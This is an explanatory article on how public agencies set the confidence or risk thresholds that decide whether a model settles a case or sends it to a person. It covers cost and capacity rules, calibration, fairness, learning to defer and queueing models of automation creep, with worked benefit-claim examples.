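# Human-review thresholds in model-assisted public decisions and the drift toward automation

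## How a case is sent to a person or settled by the system

Benefit offices, tax authorities, immigration departments and police forces handle more cases than their staff can read closely, so many of them use software to screen every case first. The software may be a statistical model trained on past cases, a language model, or a plain set of matching rules. It settles the cases that look straightforward and sends the others to an official. The human-review threshold is the cut-off score that separates the two groups.

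A small change in the threshold score can move thousands of cases out of human review, and an agency can make the change without announcing it. This leads to the worry about automation creep, in which the system settles a growing share of cases alone, or human review becomes less thorough, without anyone having decided on this as a policy.

### One claim, from application to appeal

Dana, an invented claimant, loses a warehouse job and applies online for unemployment benefit. Canada's Employment Insurance scheme processed 3,202,029 such claims in the fiscal year 2024-25, and the Government of Canada's *Employment Insurance Monitoring and Assessment Report* gives figures for several of the steps in a claim like Dana's.

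The system uses Dana's form and the former employer's record of hours worked to determine whether Dana qualifies and for how much. It also attaches a confidence score, which is its estimate of the probability that its answer is right. Dana's claim gets 0.91. The employer's record shows fewer hours than Dana reported, which lowers the score.

A score of 0.91 is reliable only if the model is calibrated, meaning that it is right in nine of every ten cases it scores 0.9. If it isn't calibrated, it might be right on 97 of every 100 claims scored 0.91, or on only 70. The agency can't tell which until someone works through a batch of those claims from scratch.

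The system then compares the score with the threshold. At a threshold of 0.90, it settles the claim and Dana gets paid without any official opening the file. At 0.95, it escalates the claim, meaning it sends the case to a person to decide or check. Agencies rarely publish their thresholds, but the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, has published one. Its email tool sends an automatic reply about changing a business address only at 80% certainty.

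Suppose the threshold is 0.95, so Dana's claim sits in a queue. The staff handling that queue may face throughput pressure, which is pressure to finish more cases per worker or per week because of backlogs, targets or staff cuts. Canada aims to issue a payment or a notice of non-payment within 28 days in 80% of cases. Simplified pandemic rules had let the system settle more claims automatically. That was a deliberate change of rules, so it doesn't count as creep. When those rules ended, automation fell, unfinished claims piled up, and the share of claims processed within 28 days dropped from 85.4% in 2021-22 to 76.2% in 2022-23. The department responded by increasing its processing officers from 3,142 in March 2022 to 4,320 a year later, and the 28-day figure recovered to 86.4%. A department without the money for a thousand more officers would have had to find another way to shorten the queue.

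Eventually an officer opens Dana's file and sees the system's proposed award. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) separates four possible outcomes of a review. The officer may catch an error, accept an error, change a correct answer, or fail to resolve the matter and escalate it. Lonkar's subject is software that reads invoices and bank statements, but the list fits a benefit claim just as well.

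Agencies often watch only the override rate, the percentage of reviewed cases in which the person departs from the system's output. That rate counts both caught errors and needless changes, and it misses the errors reviewers accept. An override rate of 3% could come from an excellent system or from inattentive reviewers with automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

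Dana's officer calls the employer, learns that the payroll clerk left out a week of overtime, and corrects the hours, which raises the award. With the threshold at 0.90, Dana would have received the lower amount and might never have learned of the error.

A claimant who suspects a mistake can appeal. In Canada, a different officer first reconsiders the decision, and a tribunal can hear the case after that. Officers reversed or changed 47.9% of the decisions they reconsidered in 2024-25. This is not an error rate for all claims, because only people who think they have lost something ask for reconsideration. About 70,000 people asked, compared with 3.2 million claims. The 47.9% also leaves out overpayments that claimants haven't noticed.

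The way to find such errors is for a person to fully examine cases drawn at random, including those the system would have passed. Canada's random check covered 504 files in 2024-25 and put payment accuracy at 93.3%, below the 95% target. A much larger Canadian programme covered 43,641 files, but it draws a set number per member of the processing staff, so it is unclear how a claim that no officer handled could be selected. In the United States, federal rules require random checks of food-stamp cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how state auditors review the file, interview the household again and collect new information. From such checks, the agriculture department, which runs the programme, estimated that over- and underpayments together came to 10.62% of benefits in fiscal 2025 (USDA, 2026).

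### Scores that run in opposite directions

Dana's score measures how sure the system is of its answer, and cases with low scores go to a person. Fraud units mostly use a risk score instead, which estimates how likely it is that something is wrong with a case, and they send cases above the threshold to a person.

Raising a confidence threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 sends more cases to staff, while raising a risk threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 sends fewer. Here, loosening a threshold means changing it so that fewer cases go to a person, and tightening it means changing it so that more do. An agency therefore loosens a risk threshold by raising it and a confidence threshold by lowering it.

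Some systems have two cut-offs. For example, *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes record-matching software that accepts pairs that almost certainly belong together, rejects pairs that clearly don't, and sends the rest to people. Moving either cut-off toward the other loosens the review requirement, because fewer pairs go to people.

### 100,000 claims at three thresholds

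The following figures are invented and assume a well-calibrated confidence score. Of 100,000 claims, 50,000 score 0.95 or more, and the model is wrong on 2% of them. Another 15,000 score between 0.90 and 0.95, with 7% wrong, and 15,000 score between 0.80 and 0.90, with 15% wrong. The remaining 20,000 score below 0.80, with 35% wrong.

The figures for hours assume that each review takes 7.5 minutes. Chohlas-Wood cites a US state that timed its food-stamp reviews at under 5 minutes for income alone and about 7.5 minutes for a broader check. Chohlas-Wood's simulation allows 10 minutes for each part of a case. At 10 minutes per review, the figures would be a third higher.

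| Confidence threshold | Automated share | Claims sent to a person | Reviewer hours | Wrong decisions that nobody sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 50,000 | 6,250 | 1,000 |
| 0.90 | 65% | 35,000 | 4,375 | 2,050 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 20,000 | 2,500 | 4,300 |

The automated share is the percentage of all cases that the system settles without a person examining them. Machine-learning researchers call it coverage and pair it with "selective risk", the error rate among the automated cases only. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a fast decision model, has the standard formulas, which in words, for a threshold τ and N cases, come to this:

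Coverage(τ) = cases scoring τ or more ÷ N

Selective risk(τ) = wrong cases scoring τ or more ÷ all cases scoring τ or more

At a threshold of 0.90, coverage is 65,000 ÷ 100,000, or 65%, and selective risk is 2,050 ÷ 65,000, or about 3.2%. At 0.80, selective risk is 5.4%.

Each step down the table saves 1,875 reviewer hours. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 adds 1,050 unseen errors, and lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80 adds another 2,250. A manager who lowers the threshold once and notices no harm has learned very little about what lowering it again would do, especially since the saved hours appear in the staffing figures and the errors aren't recorded anywhere. The best row depends on how the harm from an error compares with the expense of a review.

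Real scores are spread less evenly than those in invented examples, so the size of a change in the threshold is a poor guide to how much human review it removes. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) tested thresholds on hospital records, with a view to sorting requests for treatment approval. Accuracy among the automated cases rose with each increase in the threshold, as expected, but the share of cases automated changed very unevenly. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.8 raised that share from 0.9% to 3%, while lowering it from 0.4 to 0.2 raised it from 23% to 84%.

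### Approving, picking and ordering

The effect of a loosened threshold on a claimant depends on how the agency lets the system use the score. Public discussion tends to conflate three different uses.

In Dana's agency, the system approves claims and only people refuse them. Canada's immigration department lets software approve the eligibility part of routine visitor-visa applications, but an officer still makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*. Loosening the review threshold in a system like this gets most people approved faster and cannot produce a refusal. But some claimants get too little, like Dana at 0.90, and others get too much and face a debt when the agency finds out. Canada recovers such debts from continuing benefit payments, among other methods.

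Elsewhere the system picks cases to investigate and lets the rest through, as German tax offices do with income tax returns. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) applies a risk score to requests for an advance on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a member of staff reviews the requests that the model rates as high risk and decides whether to pay. Loosening the threshold mostly benefits people in this position, since they avoid a check. The check is fairly mild. The same document's fairness assessment found a median delay of one day for flagged requests that staff went on to approve. However, the model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff turned down flagged requests from the two groups at equivalent rates.

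Loosening the review threshold here costs public money, and the amount is hard to measure. DWP mixes a random control group into the referrals and doesn't show staff the risk rating, which is good practice. It reports that the model is around three times better than random selection at finding fraud risk, but it withholds the scale of the model's use, so outsiders can't use that ratio to work out how many frauds are missed. DWP can't work this out precisely either. Its top civil servant, Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, told members of Parliament by letter that it has no formal random enquiry programme to measure the proportion of advance requests that are fraudulent. Staff rejected about 7,000 high-risk requests over three years. DWP estimates that between £0 and £60 million of fraud got through in 2024-25.

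A system may also only set the order in which staff handle cases. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes software that reads about 25,000 letters a day and lists people who may need urgent help, for example because of suicidal thoughts or domestic abuse. The list does not affect anyone's entitlement, and letters are still handled in the ordinary way. If the threshold is loosened so that fewer letters are flagged, a person in crisis whose letter is missed waits with the rest of the post. DWP refined the thresholds after daily manual checks and reports that a larger share of the flagged letters were then real cases. The document does not include a count of the letters that the scanner missed.

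When staff can't get through a whole queue, the order of the cases determines which ones they review. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation of risk-ranked food-stamp reviews, reviewers start with the riskiest case and work down until the staff hours run out. This creates a review threshold that nobody has set and that changes with staffing.

### Four ways review can shrink

The plainest way to automate more decisions is to lower the threshold. When Dana's agency lowers its threshold from 0.95 to 0.90, the automated share rises from 50% to 65%. Anyone with a dated log of threshold values can see the change. Lonkar wants limits of this kind fixed before anyone examines the test results. This is a sensible rule, because otherwise an agency can choose whichever threshold makes the results look acceptable.

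An agency can also remove a check without changing the threshold. Many systems stop when a certain trigger occurs, whatever the score. Canada's claim automation stops when an employer has typed a comment on the record of employment, and an officer then has to read it. Since 2020 an AI model has read some of these comments instead. Its share was 47.9% in 2020-21, then 34.5%, 33.7% and 48.9% in the next three years, and 51.3% in 2024-25. The department reports that the model is 99.6% accurate. The check still exists, but the model now does about half of it. The share has not risen steadily, and the latest version of the model dates from January 2024, so the recent rise may reflect better software or easier comments as much as a desire for less review.

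A shift in the scores under a fixed threshold is harder to notice. Suppose Dana's agency keeps its threshold at 0.90, but a supplier retrains the model, and the 15,000 claims that used to score between 0.80 and 0.90 now score just above 0.90. The automated share rises from 65% to 80%. That is fine if the new model is more accurate on those claims. If the scores rose but accuracy did not, the agency now has the 4,300 unseen errors from the bottom row of the table, even though the threshold in its policy document is still 0.90.

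Language models that act as checkers can shift in a similar way without retraining. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) tested several of them on correct and faulty step-by-step solutions. In all 15 combinations of model and wording, the models became less inclined to flag anything when the preceding text contained an earlier round of audit and repair. This usefully reduced false alarms. The experiment detected no improvement in telling correct solutions from faulty ones, though it could have missed a small one.

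Finally, people may go on reviewing the same cases but look less closely. The automated share and the escalation rate then stay the same. *READY or Not* (2026) points out that the escalation rate does not measure what happens to a case after escalation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how scrutiny weakens when the volume exceeds what people can follow: reviewers come to trust the output too much, repeated approval requests tire them until they approve by reflex, and some disengage. All this can happen long before a failure becomes visible.

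In the table, a threshold of 0.95 sends 50,000 claims to a person, and 10,300 of them are wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of these, they miss 2,060, and the 1,000 automated errors bring the total to 3,060. If they catch only half, the total is 6,150. (Both rates are Chohlas-Wood's assumptions, 80% for checking a specific flagged discrepancy and 50% for searching a part of a case without one.) Loosening the threshold to 0.80 while reviewers still catch 80% would leave 5,700 errors, so tired reviewers at the strictest threshold would leave more errors than attentive ones at the loosest. The override rate would also fall as reviewers tired, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement in the system.

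Human review is sometimes reduced on purpose. In the cheapest design that Chohlas-Wood simulates, reviewers check only the discrepancies that an AI tool has flagged in a case and don't search the rest of it. Review by risk ranking alone cost about seven times as much under the main assumptions. But errors the tool missed in those cases remain, and no tool can flag income that an applicant never mentioned.

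DWP's *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching* covers software that matches the illness a claimant types into a form with a code on an official list. Staff must check and approve every match. The department lists as a risk that this human review "is not meaningful", and it responds with training and an on-screen task that reminds staff to check the code. It reports a monthly average accuracy of 91.4%. It had also planned for staff to verify a sample of live matches, but as of February 2025 this had not happened because "the operations seem to be content with the current accuracy". Staff would be content if the matches were good, but also if they had stopped checking them.

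## How the threshold is calculated

Dana's agency could set its threshold at 0.95, 0.90 or 0.80, and the scores alone are not enough to choose between them. The agency can put a price on errors and reviews, then set the threshold at the score above which a review costs more than it saves. Or it can work out how many cases its staff can review and set the threshold so that no more than that number are sent for review.

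### Putting a price on errors

The cost-based method began with machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, assigned costs to the possible decisions about a badly printed character and looked for the rule with the lowest expected cost. One possible decision was to decline to name the character, which is now called a reject option. In a public agency, declining means sending the case to a person.

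The agency needs four numbers. Let p be the system's confidence score, L the cost of a wrong decision, c the cost of a review, and e the share of reviewed cases that the reviewer gets wrong. The system is wrong with probability 1 − p, so automating a case costs (1 − p)L on average. Reviewing it costs c, plus eL for the reviewer's own mistakes. The agency should automate when

(1 − p)L < c + eL

which is the same as

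p > 1 − c/L − e

Suppose a review costs £20, a wrong decision costs £1,000 and reviewers get 1% of cases wrong. The threshold is then 1 − 20/1,000 − 0.01, or 0.97. At that score, an automated decision and a review both cost £30 on average. Automating Dana's claim, which scored 0.91, would cost £90 on average, so an officer should look at it. If a review cost only £5, the threshold would be 0.985.

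L is the hardest of the four to estimate. When a claim is underpaid, the agency pays for a reconsideration and perhaps a tribunal hearing. The claimant loses the missing money and may also face late rent and bank charges. Suppose the £1,000 loss splits evenly between them. If a finance team counts only the agency's £500, the threshold drops to 0.95, and claims scoring between 0.95 and 0.97 now go out unreviewed. About four in every hundred of those claims are wrong. The team has loosened the threshold by choosing whose losses to count, even though the model and the claims haven't changed and the formula still looks correct.

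Reversing the calculation gives the error cost that a threshold implies, even if the agency has never estimated that cost. With the same review cost and reviewers, a threshold of 0.90 makes sense only if a wrong decision costs about £222.

If officers' error rate rises from 1% to 3%, the formula lowers the threshold from 0.97 to 0.95, so officers review fewer cases as they become less accurate. A rule that sets a minimum reliability for the system and its reviewers together has the opposite effect. *READY or Not* applies such a rule to AI agents in businesses. Lowering the assumed success rate of reviewers from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to people by 23 percentage points, to 76.3%, because weaker reviewers leave less room for the system's own errors. At the lower rate, 311 of the 496 policies sent every case to a person. Two reasonable formulas can therefore lead an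 agency with bad reviewers to opposite policies, and neither includes the option of improving the reviewers.

For yes-or-no decisions, the cost rule produces two cut-offs, like those in the record-matching software. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a review costs a fifth as much as an error, so the cut-offs are 0.2 and 0.8. The system answers yes whenever the probability is above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

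### Letting staff numbers decide

Many agencies can't or won't quantify the harm of an error, but they know how many officers they have. Chow's paper also gives a rule for this situation, which fixes the share of cases the machine may leave undecided and minimises the errors among the rest. An agency can apply it by ranking cases by risk and reviewing the k riskiest, where k is the number staff can handle. The threshold is the risk score of the kth case.

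The table shows the capacity rule applied to the 100,000 invented claims. The last column shows the cost per error at which the cost rule would give the same threshold, assuming each review costs £20 and reviewers have a 1% error rate.

| Claims that staff can review | Threshold | Implied cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.95 | £500 |
| 35,000 | 0.90 | £222 |
| 20,000 | 0.80 | £105 |

If the agency loses 30% of its reviewing staff, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.90. It falls just as far if the staff stay and claims rise by 43%, as they might in a recession, because 50,000 reviews then cover only 35% of the claims. In either case the agency behaves as if an error mattered less than half as much, although nobody has changed their mind about how much error is acceptable. Hiring more officers raises the threshold, so the rule doesn't loosen it by itself but adjusts it to the budget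 and the caseload.

Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019) point out in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* that nobody knows this threshold in advance, so the agency has to estimate it from the cases. Their method uses cases whose right answers are unknown, since finding the threshold only requires counting how many cases fall on each side of it. An agency can therefore keep adjusting its threshold for years without learning how often the system is wrong.

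Software can adjust the threshold automatically. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) uses conformal prediction, a technique that produces a set of possible answers with a chosen probability of containing the right one. A case goes to a person unless the set contains exactly one answer. When reviews exceed the budget, the system raises its error allowance until the number of reviews is within budget. The statistical guarantee then holds "at the adjusted target", but that target is determined by staffing.

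The two methods can also be combined. A review delays every other case in the queue, and *Queue & AI* (2026) and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) count that delay as a penalty on reviewing, which increases as the queue grows. Some agencies also set thresholds to equalise workload between offices, so identical claims can receive different treatment.

### The curve of error against automated share

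Both rules choose a point on the same curve, which researchers call the risk-coverage curve. To draw it, an agency takes a sample of cases whose right answers it knows and sorts them from the highest confidence score to the lowest. It then works down the list, noting the error rate among all the cases so far. In the invented example, the error rate rises from 2% when the system settles half the claims to 11.3% when it settles all of them. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes a common variant that plots accuracy against the share of cases declined. According to Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), the right answers wouldn't be needed for an ideal system, because its error rate can be calculated from how the share of declined cases changes with the threshold.

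The capacity rule fixes how far along the curve the agency goes. The cost rule depends only on the next case the system would settle if the threshold moved slightly. An agency can also cap the curve's height, automating as many cases as possible while keeping the error rate among them under a target. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that all three approaches lead to the same design, with one risk estimate, one cut-off, and a random draw if many cases tie at the cut-off. Such ties are likely when simple matching rules produce only a few different scores.

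An error target is easy to explain to a minister, but it is an average, so good results on easy cases can hide bad ones on hard cases. At a threshold of 0.90, the invented system is wrong on 3.2% of the claims it settles, but on about one in ten of those right at the cut-off. Suppose the target is 5%. The lowest threshold in the table that meets it is 0.90. A supplier then halves the error rate on the easiest claims, those scoring 0.95 or more, to 1%. This reduces the average at a threshold of 0.80 from 5.4% to 4.75%, which meets the target. The agency can now lower the threshold to 0.80 and automate another 15,000 claims, 15% of them wrong, although the system is no better at those claims than before. Unseen errors would then rise from 2,050 to 3,800.

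The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has used the curve in its injury survey, which collects short written descriptions of accidents at work. The Bureau gives each description standard codes for details such as occupation, type of injury and part of the body. Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* describes how the agency looked for its threshold. Experts first recoded 1,000 cases from scratch. For every threshold between 0 and 100%, the Bureau then used the computer's code when the computer's confidence was above the threshold and the staff's code otherwise. It compared each mixture with the experts' codes to find the threshold with the best overall quality.

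This is the cost rule with the cost of review set to zero, so the system should settle a case whenever it is less likely than staff to be wrong. The staff process got 68.3% of occupation codes right. If staff were equally likely to err on every case, the threshold for occupation would be about 0.68, far below the 0.97 in the benefit example.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't publish the value it chose, and says only that the model's confidence had to exceed a "predetermined threshold". Its *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* shows that the computer assigned 26% of occupation codes in 2014 and 90% in 2019. The share fell to 65% in 2020 and was back at 89% in 2023. The Bureau replaced its model with a neural network in 2018 and with a newer type in 2021. Better software could explain much of the rise, but so could a lower threshold, and we can't tell from the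 published figures how much each contributed.

### When the score is wrong

The cost rule treats the score as a true probability. If the system is overconfident, and its decisions on claims scored 0.97 are right only 93% of the time, the agency accepts £70 of expected error to avoid £30 of review, while believing the expected error is £30. The threshold in the policy document still follows from the formula, so an auditor who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

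Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and declined cases when the model's probability estimates are wrong. They propose a separate threshold for each possible answer, which helped in tests on remote-sensing images. If a benefit agency's model tended to overestimate the probability of full awards, the agency could similarly require more confidence for a full award than for a partial one.

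The capacity rule works better with bad scores because it needs only the order of the cases, and an overconfident system can still rank them correctly. If every score is inflated in the same way, the same k claims reach the officers. Franc and colleagues build their methods on this weaker requirement. A threshold that an agency reads off a measured curve, as the Bureau did, is safe for the same reason, at least until the cases or the model change.

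Checking calibration above the threshold requires random checks, and small samples give imprecise estimates. If an agency checks 500 random claims scoring around 0.97 and finds 15 errors, the error rate matches the expected 3%, but the true rate could still be anywhere between about 1.5% and 4.5%. The upper end is close to the 5% error rate expected at a score of 0.95, the other threshold in the cost example. Canada's 504 randomly checked files had to cover every kind of claim, which left fewer files for each kind.

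A confidence score can be misleading when a case is new. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish novel cases, which are unlike anything in the training data, from ambiguous ones, where the evidence supports more than one answer. Many common models cannot measure novelty and may give an unfamiliar case a high score. When Covid cases appeared in the 2020 survey, Bureau of Labor Statistics staff coded every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" by hand, whatever the model's confidence, which lowered the automated share. The Bureau let the model code these cases again once the training data included them. The automated share for the type of injury also fell, from 95% to 72%, in 2023, when a new classification of injuries took effect. These declines are useful evidence about drift because they show an agency returning work to people when its system was less able to handle the cases.

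### One threshold, two groups

A score can be calibrated for claimants as a whole but badly miscalibrated for some groups. In the invented example, 1,000 of the 50,000 claims that score 0.95 or more are wrong. Suppose 40,000 of these claims come from people with one steady employer and 10,000 from people with several part-time jobs, and each group has 500 wrong claims. The error rate is then 5% for the second group, compared with 2% overall. At £1,000 an error, each automated claim in the second group costs £50 on average, so an officer should review them all.

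In that example, the agency can fix the problem by recalibrating the score or by setting a higher threshold for people with several jobs. But perfect calibration within each group doesn't remove every difference between groups. In the next example, each group has 10,000 people, and the risk score is either 10% or 1% and is perfectly calibrated for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
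| Scored 10% and sent to a person | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Scored 1% and passed | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| Sound cases sent to a person | 900 of 9,810 (9%) | 2,700 of 9,630 (28%) |
| Faulty cases passed | 90 of 190 (47%) | 70 of 370 (19%) |

A person in group B with nothing wrong in their file is three times as likely to be checked as a similar person in group A, while the system misses nearly half of group A's faulty cases. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) cites earlier proofs that, outside trivial cases, a score cannot be calibrated and also have equal rates of both kinds of error across groups. If faulty cases are more common in one group than another, the agency has to choose which kind of fairness to give up.

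In DWP's model for benefit advances, flagged requests from UK and non-UK nationals were about equally likely to be legitimate, but a larger share of non-UK nationals than UK nationals had a legitimate request delayed. A delayed applicant could therefore fairly call the model unequal, even though DWP could fairly call it accurate for both groups.

### Learning when to hand over

The formulas so far use one reviewer error rate for every case, but real reviewers are better at some cases than others. Madras and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detection model that is unreliable on a rare, unpigmented type. An ordinary reject option would send such cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting that type, the patient is better off with the model's answer.

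Madras and colleagues propose a method called learning to defer. Training adjusts the model and the hand-over rule together to reduce the total of the model's errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the cases it hands over. The simplest version hands over a case when the person is more likely to be right than the model. Madras and colleagues prove that the older reject option is a special case of learning to defer, in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

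In the cost rule, e becomes a separate number for each kind of case. Suppose officers get 1% of ordinary payroll claims wrong and 8% of self-employed claims. If a review costs £20 and an error costs £1,000, the threshold is 0.97 for payroll claims and 0.90 for self-employed ones. Training the two parts together also helps because the model does not have to learn cases it will hand over anyway.

Madras and colleagues tested learning to defer with simulated decision-makers, some of them biased or inconsistent, because data on real decisions were hard to get. It made the combined system more accurate or fairer, partly by sending fewer cases to people who judged them badly. This is uncomfortable for claimants, because if officers treat some group harshly, the trained rule may stop sending that group's cases to an officer at all. That may well produce fairer decisions, but it also lets the agency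 leave the officers' harsh treatment uncorrected.

Reviewers' performance also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The paper presents a hand-over rule that tracks such changes and automates more as the person gets worse. On an image-labelling task with a simulated labeller whose accuracy fell sharply partway through, the system reached 93.7% accuracy, compared with 90.4% under ordinary learning to defer. The gain was similar when that labeller's real answers were replayed. The improvement came mostly from the usual pattern of decline, which the system had learned in training. Withholding all information about the labeller's current performance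 lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points.

In a benefit office, a rule like this would cause automation creep by design, because overworked officers make more mistakes and the system would then take more of their cases. Each transfer might be statistically justified, yet human review would shrink without anyone having decided to reduce it. Mou and colleagues warn that this can weaken human oversight if the model itself errs. They also note that the system measures a person's performance only on the cases it sends them, so if it rarely sends any, it cannot detect when that performance recovers. Occasionally referring cases to that person on purpose would solve this, much as random checks solve the corresponding problem with automated decisions.

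Agencies would struggle to use learning to defer at present. It needs a large set of cases with both the right answer and the officer's own answer, and the data become outdated when staff leave. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) avoids this training by using the model's uncertainty instead. In tests where few labels were available, its method was more accurate than learning to defer with 8.7% as many expert labels. Even with enough data, learning to defer picks either the model or the person, and *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows that this can fall short when each has information the other lacks. Dana's officer needed both the system's record and the phone call to the employer.

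### The case for automating more

The best evidence for automating more comes from the same injury survey. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) compared a neural network with the Bureau's manual process, which included consistency checks and state and national reviews. The network made an estimated 39% fewer errors. It chose the right code for what happened in the accident 69.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the manual process. Where the system is this much better than its reviewers, a high threshold makes decisions worse and costs more.

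Claimants waiting for a reviewer are waiting for money, and the cost rule as written leaves out the cost of that wait. Suppose the wait costs a claimant £20. Adding this to the cost of a review lowers the threshold in the first example from 0.97 to 0.95, the same drop as when the claimant's losses from errors were left out. An agency that counts claimants' losses from errors but not from waiting will review too many cases, and one that does the opposite will review too few. The £20 is invented, as almost any figure an agency used here would be. *Queue & AI* includes delay in its model but doesn't measure its effects on people.

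How far the injury results apply to other decisions depends on what a reviewer can find out. The Bureau's staff chose codes from a few lines of text, the same text the computer had. Many cases had no clear answer. When regional experts coded the 1,000 cases separately, they agreed with each other only 70.4% of the time on average. A benefit officer can phone an employer or ask the claimant for a payslip, so the officer's error rate may be far below the system's on claims where the record is wrong. An officer who only glances at the system's answer and clicks "approve" adds nothing, and the case for automating that step is strong.

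Review doesn't always help most on the riskiest cases. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) divides review time among cases using estimates of the system's error on each case and of how a person's error falls with effort. Suppose the system has a 40% chance of being wrong on one claim and an officer has a 35% chance. On a second claim, the system has a 10% chance and the officer 1%. The capacity rule sends the first claim to the officer because it is riskier, which lowers the chance of error by 5 points, although reviewing the second would lower it by 9. An agency that ranked claims by how much review reduces error could make fewer mistakes without hiring anyone, but it would first have to measure how often its own officers are wrong.

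## Models of how workload moves the threshold

The cost rule assumes a fixed cost per review, £20 in the benefit example. In a working office that cost rises with the queue, so a threshold calculated from it moves with the workload, even if nobody is careless. Models of the process can show that each step toward less review makes sense to the person taking it, but not how many agencies have taken those steps.

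### When mistakes come back

Bartolucci and Vivo, in *Queue & AI*, treat an office as a single queue. Tasks arrive at an average rate λ, software drafts an answer to each at almost no cost, and a reviewer spends r hours checking the draft. The chance that an error survives the check is

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr)

Here p₀ is the chance of an error in an unchecked draft, p∞ is the chance of an error that no amount of checking would find, and κ measures the reviewer's skill. The reviewer finds the most errors in the first minutes of checking and fewer in each further minute.

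Errors that survive review can create rework for the same team, such as a complaint, a correction or an appeal. If rework takes μ hours on average, a task uses r + p(r)μ hours of staff time in total. In the paper's main example, reviewers check each draft for half an hour, 15% of drafts come back, and each of those takes roughly another two hours and twenty minutes. A task therefore takes 0.85 hours on average, compared with one hour by hand.

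The software saves 15% of staff time, but the queue may still get longer. A standard result in queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, gives the average wait before anyone starts on a task:

Wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average time per task

Utilisation, ρ, is the share of the time that the team is busy, and c² measures how much the time per task varies.

The first term grows very quickly as utilisation nears 100%. It is 4 at 80% utilisation (0.8/0.2), 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. An office that goes from 80% to 95% takes on only about 19% more work but makes its average wait nearly five times as long, though a finance department may see only an efficient office.

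Because of the second term, software that saves time can still lengthen a queue. In the example, manual tasks all take about an hour, so c² is only 0.10. Most tasks done with the software take half an hour and a few take nearly three, which raises c² to 1.25. By the formula, the software lengthens the average wait from 50 to 60 minutes if 0.6 tasks arrive per hour, but shortens it from about five hours to three if 0.9 arrive.

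Some offices receive work faster than their staff can finish it. If 1.1 one-hour tasks arrive every hour and the team can do one, the queue never stops growing. Bartolucci and Vivo derive the smallest share of tasks that must go through the software to stop the growth, which in this example is about 61%. Such an agency has a good reason to automate, because claimants would otherwise wait longer every month.

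The calculation is accurate only if it counts all the rework. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that the software looks more efficient than it is if its errors affect customers, other teams or later reporting periods. In a benefit office, a claimant who doesn't notice an underpayment won't return to have it corrected. If half of the errors go unreported in this way, the office's logs show 0.675 hours a task instead of 0.85, and the software appears to save twice as much time as it does.

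### Why a busy reviewer checks less

The model then lets reviewers choose how long to spend on each draft. A reviewer glances at the draft and estimates the probability π that it contains an error. This is a risk score, so drafts above the threshold get a check. Let K be the loss if an error escapes, and let θ be the cost of an hour of the reviewer's time, including the delay to everyone in the queue. Assuming that enough checking would find every error, the reviewer chooses r to minimise

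θr + Kπe^(−κr)

The first moments of checking reduce the expected loss at a rate of κKπ per hour and cost θ per hour. Checking is worth starting only if κKπ is greater than θ, which puts the review threshold at

π* = θ/(κK)

When the queue makes reviewers' time scarcer, θ rises and the threshold rises with it, so reviewers check fewer drafts. They also spend less time on each draft above the threshold, because the optimal review time is ln(κKπ/θ)/κ, which falls as θ rises.

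Bartolucci and Vivo derive the threshold θ from the queue, since checking lengthens the queue and each extra minute of checking causes more delay when the queue is longer. In their example, the threshold rises from 0.106 to 0.329 when more of the drafts are risky but tasks arrive at the same rate. A draft with a 30% chance of being wrong, which a reviewer would have checked before, now goes out unread. For a draft with a 50% chance of being wrong, checking time falls from 46 minutes to 13. Utilisation rises only from 50% to 62%, so the team is still far from overloaded. Reviewers therefore check less when more of the drafts need checking, even though the model doesn't include fatigue, which experiments measure separately.

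The paper describes the rise in the threshold as plausible but "not automatic", because less checking creates more rework. The equations can also have several solutions. The paper reports the one with the shortest queue, and in the others, offices have longer queues and check even less.

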